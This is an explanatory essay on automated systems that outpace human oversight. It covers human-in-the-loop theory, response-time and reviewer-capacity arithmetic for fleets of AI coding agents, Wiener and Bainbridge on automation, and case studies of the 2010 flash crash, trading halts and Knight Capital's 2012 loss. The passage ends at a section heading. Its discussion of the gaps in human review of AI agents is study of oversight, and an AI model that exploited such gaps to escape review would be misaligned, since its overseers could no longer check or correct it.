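# Automated systems that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for human oversight

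## How removing people makes a system too fast or too large to review

An automated system can act faster than people can respond, or produce more than they can check. This can happen with stock-trading programs, missile defences, software that blocks network intrusions and, lately, large teams of AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, with tools such as a code editor). The problem often begins when engineers design the system without a human operator. The system then runs at a pace that suits machines, and anyone who later wants a person to check its work may find that nobody can, or that nobody will pay for it.

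### What designers gain by leaving people out

The reasons for leaving the operator out are mostly sound. A person takes time to react, gets tired, and needs a readable display of what the process is doing. A process with no operator can run through the night at the speed of its hardware, and its owner can start a second or a thousandth copy without hiring anyone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated AI researchers could work in parallel, around the clock, as long as there is computing power to run them. Automating weapons has a similar appeal. In *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave three reasons why a military might take the human out of the choice of target: speed, the loss of radio contact,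 and the fear that other countries will do it anyway.

People are removed from automated systems partly because of designers' attitudes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London who wrote about the control rooms of industrial plants, described designers who want to eliminate the human operator because they regard him as unreliable and inefficient. She objected that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves him the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually with little support for doing them. Nearly forty years later, Cowen and Williams (2021) made the same complaint in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, calling the operator a "complete afterthought" for the teams that design weapons, though they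 work for a company that specialises in human factors and so have an interest in saying this.

Bainbridge noted that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where a quicker method exists. Designers who no longer have to display those details to a person can use the quicker method, but the resulting process is hard to follow if someone later needs to examine it.

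*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built over five months, with the company's coding agent, Codex, writing every line. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), producing around a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that this took roughly a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Single runs often lasted six hours or more while the engineers slept. The team organized the code primarily for Codex to read, and secondarily for people. Engineers could review a change before it was merged but did not have to, because, as Lopopolo puts it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive."

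That tradeoff is reasonable for an internal product with a few hundred users, and Lopopolo concedes that it would be irresponsible where output is low. It depends on most mistakes being reversible actions, unlike a missile launch. A reversible action is one that people can look at and then undo in full, knowing what that will take.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role by their position relative to a system's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in the loop*, the system acts only after that person approves. With a person *on the loop*, it acts unless the person stops it; a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode works this way. With people *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody can step in.

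The labels apply to a task, and a single machine may carry out several. A self-driving car might change lanes with nobody able to intervene while a passenger still chooses the destination, so whether "the car" is autonomous has no single answer. The same distinction applies to Lopopolo's remark that humans "always remain in the loop" on the Codex project. They are in the loop when deciding what to build, but at best on the loop when a given change is merged, and some of that work happens while they are asleep.

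People can also be involved to different degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a procedure can calculate, and treats the human as an outside source that a program may consult. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only halt the program, so the machine alone determines the answer and the person decides only whether it is delivered. At the other extreme, the program consults the person repeatedly and the replies change the result. Trivial monitoring takes few resources but leaves the person passive, which in the researchers' view makes it especially prone to fatigue, excessive trust in the machine, and lack of courage to press the button. Their argument rests on theory and other people's studies, not a new experiment, but it does identify a weakness of stop buttons, which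 is that they give the person no part in the work and so no running knowledge of it.

A person may be on the loop by design but have little control in practice. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel for emergencies. The wheel adds real safety at low speed with an attentive driver. At highway speed in dense traffic, with a driver who has stopped paying attention, Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control". A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on robotic weapons counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was limited enough. A system can therefore move the person from *on* the loop to *out of* it by getting faster, even if no one changes the design.

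### Too little time

How fast is too fast depends on two lengths of time. *Response time* is everything people need from start to finish:

response time = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

The *review window* runs from the first sign of a problem to the point at which nobody can undo the harm. Review fails when the response time is longer than the review window. How much damage accumulates in the meantime is simple multiplication:

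harm before the stop = rate of harm × response time

Suppose a faulty program corrupts 200 customer records a second and its operators need five minutes to shut it down. It will corrupt 60,000 records. If it also overwrites the last clean backup after four minutes, those records are lost for good. Better training might halve the response time, and so halve the damage. But a program limited to two records a second would corrupt only 600 in the same five minutes, even if the operators responded no faster. These figures assume a steady rate and a fault that operators notice immediately. If they don't notice it for an hour, the program corrupts records for an extra hour.

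Scharre calls this quantity damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, it depends on the hazard of the task, the speed of engagements, the delay before correction, and the weapon's range and ammunition supply. Ammunition limits the harm because a weapon that runs out stops firing, even if no one has noticed the failure. Identical systems share the same software flaw, so a hundred of them may fail in the same way at the same time, and Scharre argues that militaries should add up the damage potential of every copy in service.

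Some industries made response time a design rule long ago. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for safety systems that keep a plant within safe limits without relying on operator action for about the first 30 minutes after the need for protection appears. That allowance is generous, even though it applies to trained staff in a purpose-built room. Bainbridge had already made a similar distinction between slow and fast failures. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

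Automation that works well can also leave people less time to intervene. Bainbridge warned that a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault will hold the readings steady and hide the trend until it is beyond control. Operators then see the first sign of the fault only after most of the useful time has passed.

### Too much to check

Volume defeats review even where each action is slow and harmless enough to wait. The backlog grows without end when

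arrivals per hour × hours per review > number of reviewers

If a company runs 1,000 AI agents and each submits one change to the company's code every two hours, reviewers receive 500 changes an hour. At 15 minutes per review, the company needs 125 reviewers working without a break. The problem is the number of agents, since each one works slowly enough for a person to follow comfortably.

If 100 reviewers are on duty at all hours and together clear 400 changes an hour, the queue grows by 100 an hour and reaches 2,400 after a day. A new change then waits six hours for review. If a faulty change is already running during that wait, the shortage of reviewers adds six hours to the response time. Even if the company hires 125 reviewers, they clear only 4,000 of each day's 12,000 changes if they work eight-hour days while the agents run around the clock. Covering all three shifts takes 375 people,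 not counting cover for breaks.

Managers can get by with fewer reviewers if they shorten each review. At five minutes a review, 42 people are enough, though they might not catch much in that time. The Codex project shows how much the workload depends on the length of a review. Its engineers merged 3.5 pull requests each per day, and at 15 minutes apiece they could have reviewed them all in under an hour. But a million lines spread over 1,500 pull requests comes to about 670 lines each. If a proper reading takes an hour and a half, review takes more than five hours of every engineer's day. Lopopolo reports that human capacity for checking quality did become the bottleneck, and that the team moved almost all review to other agents. The engineers had also been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code, which they automated because it did not scale either.

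Automation can add reviewing capacity as well as use it up. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave far more complete logs and intermediate reasoning than human researchers do, that companies can monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept, and that researchers relieved of routine coding could spend the time on oversight. Those researchers could instead spend it making the next model more capable. The size of what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets, depends on how much reviewing capacity automation adds and how much it uses up.

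### Wiener's two time scales

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, disputes the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Its author, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism is of no practical use. Similarly, a driver who reacts only when he senses the danger may already have hit the wall. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance, and where it does not, human slowness can nullify control.

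Wiener then argued that the power to intervene is not enough, because people need feedback to act. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves are healthy but who cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its position. Even with a working off switch, if a machine takes in data faster than its makers can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

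In one of Wiener's examples, the process is slow, but the person overseeing it is even slower to notice a problem. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener generalised from this that trouble arises wherever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

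Wiener argued all of this from illustrations and offered no measurements of how long people take. His main practical advice has aged less well than his diagnosis. He wrote that if nobody can interfere once the machine has started, its makers had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. That requires people to foresee everything beforehand, and complex systems keep behaving in ways nobody foresaw. Scharre recounts that on the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, all the onboard computers on eight aircraft failed when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had missed how crossing it would affect the software.

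### Why supervisors get slower

Wiener treated human slowness as fixed, but Bainbridge showed that automation makes it worse by eroding what people need to step in.

Operators of an automated process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and sets it swinging around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have only a beginner's skill when something goes wrong and they have to take over. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often and learn a process mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

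A supervisor also lacks a current picture of the process. When plants were controlled manually, operators would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor called in by an alarm has no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or take time to gather more, which the process may not allow.

Monitoring an automated system is also no substitute for operating it. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors more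 quickly than a person, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training one.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows that operators can notice a problem quickly and still fail to understand it. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within eleven seconds. But they never correctly understood the situation, and they made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft. Scharre puts part of the blame on poor interfaces and opaque automation, so the crash cannot be attributed to loss of skill alone.

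*Ironies of Automation* is a short review of other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and some of the evidence in it favours automation. In one comparison Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a simulated cockpit with many demands. Automation helps when people have too much to do. Still, the review's concern about skill continues in recent work on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report figures on productivity and on their use of coding agents, but none that measure whether staff understand the work.

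### When review has to come back

Daniel Susser, a philosopher then at Penn State, adds in *Decision Time* (2022) that the facts, like the supervisor's review, can take time to arrive. He distinguishes four things that automation changes about a decision: its duration, its timing (whether it comes before or after the conduct in question), its frequency, and its "lived time" (how the people subject to it experience it).

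On duration, Susser's example is a social media message that threatens to kill someone. Later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. Even a very capable moderation system would get this wrong if it ruled within a second, because the later posts would not exist yet. On timing, near-instant judgement lets a company block a post or a payment before it goes through instead of dealing with it afterwards, and Susser expects designers to tend towards blocking unless someone gives them a reason not to. On frequency, a credit score that once changed about monthly can now respond to each thing a borrower does, which leaves less time to notice a mistake and recover from it. On lived time, Susser speculates that people cannot contest a decision they had no time to understand.

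The most useful idea for judging automated systems is what Susser calls displacement, in which speeding up the start of a process can move the slow work to the end. Social media companies automated moderation and for some time accepted the errors as a consequence of scale. Then users demanded a right to challenge decisions, and the companies had to build long and costly appeals processes. The system looked efficient throughout if only the initial decisions were measured. Susser asks whether the speed was worth anything if slow human review has to return in the end. The answer depends on the case. A company that automates a million easy rulings and hears a thousand appeals still saves a great deal of labour, but the saving disappears when errors are common or need correcting sooner than an appeal allows.

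Susser also argues that acceleration is a choice, and one of his cases supports this. Facebook was able to provide slower, more careful review, but it limited that to politicians and celebrities and gave ordinary users the fast version.

*Lock-in* occurs when slowing a system or restoring human review would have consequences its operators won't accept. It has four sources. The first is a physical deadline, when an event such as an incoming rocket attack would be over before a person could approve a response. The second is rivalry, when anyone who slows down alone loses to competitors or enemies who keep going. The third is volume, when the work needs more reviewers than the operator could afford. The fourth, and the slowest to set in, is lost skill or dependence, when staff can no longer do the work themselves or the organisation cannot function while the system is off.

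## Two trading failures: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

Most shares and futures in the United States trade on electronic exchanges, where a computer matches offers to buy with offers to sell. Unmatched offers wait in the order book. When the book holds many offers, a trader can sell a large amount without moving the price much, but when it holds few, even a small sale can push the price down sharply.

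High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, hold each position briefly and try to finish the day owning very little. They make small profits on a huge number of trades, partly by standing ready to buy from anyone who wants to sell, and partly by reacting to news before slower traders can withdraw their old offers. Much of this trading takes place in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that about 99 E-mini contracts, worth roughly $5 million, changed hands every second in early May 2010, and that high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of the volume. No person approves these trades one by one. Employees choose a strategy and some limits, then watch the results, so they are on the loop at best. A firm that slowed its programs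 when its rivals did not would lose business to them.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous on the afternoon of 6 May, mainly about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The main account of what followed is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a joint investigation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

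Waddell & Reed sold through a program that aimed for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the staff report that Kirilenko and colleagues quote. In other words:

contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

If the market had traded 50,000 contracts in the last minute, the program was set to sell 4,500 in the next. This 9% rule was a pre-set limit, a bound on what, how much or how fast a system may act, which people approve before it runs. The rule is sensible on an ordinary day, when heavy volume usually means that plenty of people want to buy. But volume also rises when frightened traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and then the program sells faster just as real buyers become scarce. On 6 May the sale took about twenty minutes. Within the twelve months before the crash, the same company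 had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

At first, high-frequency traders and other middlemen bought what the program sold. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all these firms never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed meant to sell. Once they had bought as much as they wanted to hold, they began selling too, largely to one another. In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, according to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of what it had held that morning.

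Some buyers had left the market because of safety measures. Many trading firms had installed automatic halts, which stop activity when some measure crosses a preset threshold so that people can decide what to do next. As prices plunged, these halts switched off the firms' programs so that managers could check whether the prices were real and how much the firm stood to lose. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that hardly any buyers were left.

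Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), paused trading in the E-mini. The safeguard is meant to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Before executing stop orders, the exchange's computer checks whether they would move the E-mini more than six index points, which was about half a per cent at the time. If they would, it stops matching trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

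When the pause began at 2:45:28, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was back near its level before the fall.

Individual shares had no equivalent pause, and many kept falling after the futures had turned. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), whose paper also has the main title *The Flash Crash*. Trades at a cent were possible because some firms had posted extremely low offers to buy as placeholders, which they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges agreed that evening to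 cancel these trades, but an investor whose shares had sold at 55% below the earlier price had to accept the loss.

### What caused the crash

The regulators' staff blamed a large sale, carried out too quickly and with no attention to price, in a market that was already short of buyers. The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected the next day, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and that the seller had accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that more than half of the order sold while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed had made a similar defence when the investigation began, telling FOW that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily (*Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

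Both companies had reason to play down the sale, though their figures are consistent with the staff's. The staff found that the program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell, which leaves about 40,000 for the recovery. But a seller's share of volume is a poor measure of its pressure on prices when middlemen are trading so heavily with one another. A better measure is how much more long-term investors sold than they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues put that excess at 33,944 contracts during the fall, almost the amount the program sold in the same period. Other investors were also buying and selling, so the match is not conclusive, but it makes the sale hard to dismiss as insignificant.

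The speed of the sale probably mattered as well as its size. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with those their model predicted from the size of the sales. In 2010 prices fell further than predicted and then recovered. They take this as a sign that rapid selling made the temporary fall worse.

Other researchers put more weight on the splitting of American trading among many exchanges. Normally traders keep prices in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, so that a large seller in one market had to depend on the buyers in that market alone. The stocks whose prices diverged first across exchanges were also the first to crash, as they explained to INSEAD Knowledge,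 a business school's magazine. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, likewise found that the most extreme price moves could be explained in part by how widely trading was split. These findings are compatible with the staff's account, and they explain why the damage spread so far from the futures market where Waddell & Reed was selling.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders in general. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms did not significantly change how they traded as prices fell, whereas slower market makers, who also act as middlemen, did. High-frequency traders could still have made the fall worse, because their usual pattern included selling just before a drop in price. The paper is not wholly independent of the official account, since several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the staff report drew on an early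 version of the paper.

The dispute reopened in 2015, when the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The agency accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders, and alleged that this had contributed to the market conditions behind the crash. Fortune (2016) reported that Sarao had about $200 million in sell orders, over a fifth of all orders in the period, and altered them thousands of times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted the CFTC's allegations under a settlement the agency proposed (CFTC, 2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail, and prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed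 for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They examined every order in the top ten price levels of the E-mini book, timed to the millisecond, and found that large imbalances far from the current price, where he placed his orders, had almost no effect on later prices. Their results fit the staff's explanation better. They cannot rule out that some programs reacted to such orders, because the trading firms' code is not public.

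They are also unsure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later, so traders saw stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Perhaps traders came back because they could now tell which prices to trust. The CME Group favors the pause as the explanation. It told Congress in May 2010 that futures and shares had fallen together until the pause, when futures stopped falling but shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. This is good evidence on timing, but it comes from a single event and from the company that built the pause.

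If the pause did help, it helped without anyone understanding the cause of the crash. The staff took almost five months to publish their explanation, and researchers were still arguing about it a decade later, so nobody could have worked it out in the four and a half minutes available. The five-second pause was long enough for programs, and for traders already at their screens, to put new offers into an empty order book, but anyone who wanted to check their positions, telephone a colleague and decide whether to trade again would have needed minutes.

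### Halts for single stocks and for the whole market

The United States already had market-wide trading halts in 2010, but none was triggered on 6 May. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index fell slightly less than that. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of halts for single stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. But the halt came only after somebody had traded at the bad price, so one mistaken trade could set it off. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that in May 2012 the agency approved a replacement, limit up-limit down, which prevents such trades.

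The newer system sets a band around a stock's reference price, normally its average price over the last five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most others, and it is wider near the start and end of the day. No exchange may execute a trade outside the band. For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only between $38 and $42. If sellers push the best offer down to $38, a fifteen-second countdown begins. If buyers take up those offers before it ends, normal trading continues. Otherwise, all exchanges stop trading the stock for five minutes, and the exchange where it is listed reopens it with an auction.

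The SEC also revised the market-wide halts, which now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

A halt also needs a rule for restarting, because prices can be just as disorderly when trading resumes. The exchange in Chicago calculates the price at which the reopening auction would clear. According to the CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, if that price is too far from the last one, the contract stays closed for another interval and the computer checks again, up to a fixed number of times.

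### How the halts performed

The single-stock system had its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy sent share prices down at the opening bell. It halted trading 1,278 times that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. An SEC commissioner estimated in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* that about 85% of the halts hit exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and is traded like a share itself. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, some funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth.

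Part of the trouble came from how the system set the reference price. When a fund had no trades in the opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. The exchanges' own analysis, which the SEC describes, found that this often skewed the reference price, and that most halts were in securities with no opening trade. Suppose the stocks a fund holds are worth $48 per fund share, but the best offer to buy the fund is $30 and the best offer to sell is $52. The midpoint is $41. With a 10% band, the fund may trade only between $36.90 and $45.10, so no one can pay the $48 it is worth. When buyers return and the price climbs to the top of the band, the system halts trading, even though the price is moving toward the fund's value. Each halt also makes it harder for traders to buy the fund and sell the stocks it holds, which would bring the two prices together.

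The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, argued that the limits had worked and agreed with exchange executives who blamed flaws in the trading rules, not the funds. It had an interest in clearing the funds, but a later correction to the rules supports its view that they were flawed. From July 2016, when a security has no opening trade, the system uses the previous day's closing price to set the price band. In the example, the band would run from $45 to $55, and the fund could trade at $48 immediately.

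The market-wide halts were first tested during the pandemic, when they stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the opening bell. The index still finished that day 12% lower, but the bad news was real, and no pause could have restored the previous week's prices. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and concluded in 2021 that they had calmed the market without doing harm. However, its members had helped to run or design the system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

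China's experience was much worse. On 1 January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a fifteen-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. Its spokesman blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt locks them in and so trigger it. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anybody who did not sell soon after the first halt risked being unable to sell at all that day.

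### A fast market with no common halt

On 10 October 2025 something similar to the flash crash happened in the cryptocurrency market, which had never adopted shared trading halts. Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock, and many let customers bet with borrowed money. A customer might put up $1,000 to control $10,000 worth of bitcoin. If bitcoin falls by nearly 10%, the customer's money is almost gone, and the exchange's software sells the position without human approval, which traders call liquidation. The forced sale lowers the price further, which can wipe out the next customer, much as a cascade of stop orders does.

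Late that Friday, after American stock markets had closed, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to around $105,000 within the day, and some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value. Over 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to be worth a dollar dropped to about 65 cents, though it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance had been valuing customers' collateral at the price on its own exchange, so its software liquidated customers based on that lower price. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Some exchanges had so few buyers that they also closed other customers' winning bets to cover the losses.

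A halt across exchanges would have given Binance's staff a chance to notice that the token's price was wrong before the software acted on it. It might also have caused problems. Customers who had borrowed too much would still have owed the money when trading resumed, and a trader who held bitcoin on one exchange and a bet against it on another would have been unable to change either position. Unlike in 2010, there was also real news, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. A halt by a single exchange would do less, because the price would keep falling everywhere else. Liquidations are also harder to reverse than the trades of May 2010. The customers had lost their positions for good, so they did not benefit when bitcoin partly recovered over the weekend.

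### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars of shares, and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

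Knight sent its orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders according to how many shares were available at each exchange. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold, and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved that counter to another part of the program. They did not test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

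In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The engineers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, and to use the marker that had once switched on Power Peg to switch on the new function. From 27 July they installed the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. As a result, the marker still started Power Peg on the eighth server.

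At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that named SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, which gave Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before it could lose money. The company missed the warning because the emails were not designed as alerts, employees did not generally review them, and nobody's job included reading them.

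When trading began, the eighth server sent out child orders continuously, regardless of how many had already been filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 ordinary customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short.

Senior staff at Knight quickly noticed a large volume of positions building up at the opening in an account used for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight's systems had no control to stop orders once the account passed it. The monitoring screen sounded no alarm and did not show the limit, so staff had to know it by heart. Under the heavy load, the screen also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. Since several kinds of trade ended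 up in the same account, staff could not easily tell where the positions were coming from.

Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response when something breaks immediately after an update. This restored the old code, and new customer orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

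In 2010 the futures exchange had stopped trading without knowing why prices were falling, which gave traders a few seconds to return. Knight's staff tried to understand the fault first, and the firm kept losing money while they did. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. It was probably uneven, especially after the failed repair, but even simply unplugging everything after five minutes might have saved Knight about $400 million. That would also have stopped customers' genuine orders, and without clear instructions, a technician would have had to take responsibility for it in the middle of an emergency.

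The trading halts introduced after the flash crash could not stop Knight's losses, because they were triggered by sharp changes in a stock's price and Knight could lose a great deal without causing one. The SEC identified 37 stocks whose prices moved more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades. In many of the others, Knight was trading badly at fairly normal prices. Knight could not undo most of the damage, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. It needed emergency money from investors within days, and the following year it merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

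### The market access rule

Knight was supposed to have protections against this. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, and most of it had applied since July 2011. The rule makes brokers responsible for controlling every order that reaches an exchange through them, whether it comes from a customer or from their own programs. Its most important controls must work before an order leaves the broker. Software must reject any order that would take the customer or the firm over a credit or capital threshold the firm has set in advance. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or resemblance to orders the firm has just sent. A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

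Knight's positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, counting purchases and sales together. If the company had capped its total exposure at $100 million and connected that cap to SMARS, the orders would have stopped after about 41 seconds. Even a $500 million cap would have stopped them in under three and a half minutes, with a loss of about $35 million at the average rate. These estimates assume steady trading, but they show why the threshold can be simple. It does need to add purchases and sales together, because Knight's nearly cancelled out. Subtracting one from the other would have shown only about $350 million of exposure at the end, when the true total was about $6.65 billion.

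The missing safeguards did not require new technology. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies when losses reached a limit. In the SEC's view, a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to make offers in the live market, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other programs could also send bad orders.

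Knight had also checked itself against the new rule and concluded that it complied. Its compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. This was not quite what the rule required, but nobody noticed. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, and to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls.

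The rule would probably not have stopped Waddell & Reed's sale. The company had a $75 billion portfolio and a real reason to sell, and its program sent the order in small pieces, none of which would have looked like a mistake to a broker. A price limit could have slowed the sale, but Waddell & Reed would have had to set one itself and accept that it might be left with unsold contracts if prices kept falling.

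## Why stock exchanges and trading firms cannot slow down alone

The market access rule required all brokers to check their orders, so it put none of them at a disadvantage. No similar rule requires slower trading, so a firm or an exchange that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. Researchers can measure this pressure to stay fast unusually well in trading, because exchanges' computers record every attempt to be first.

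### How a stale quote starts a race

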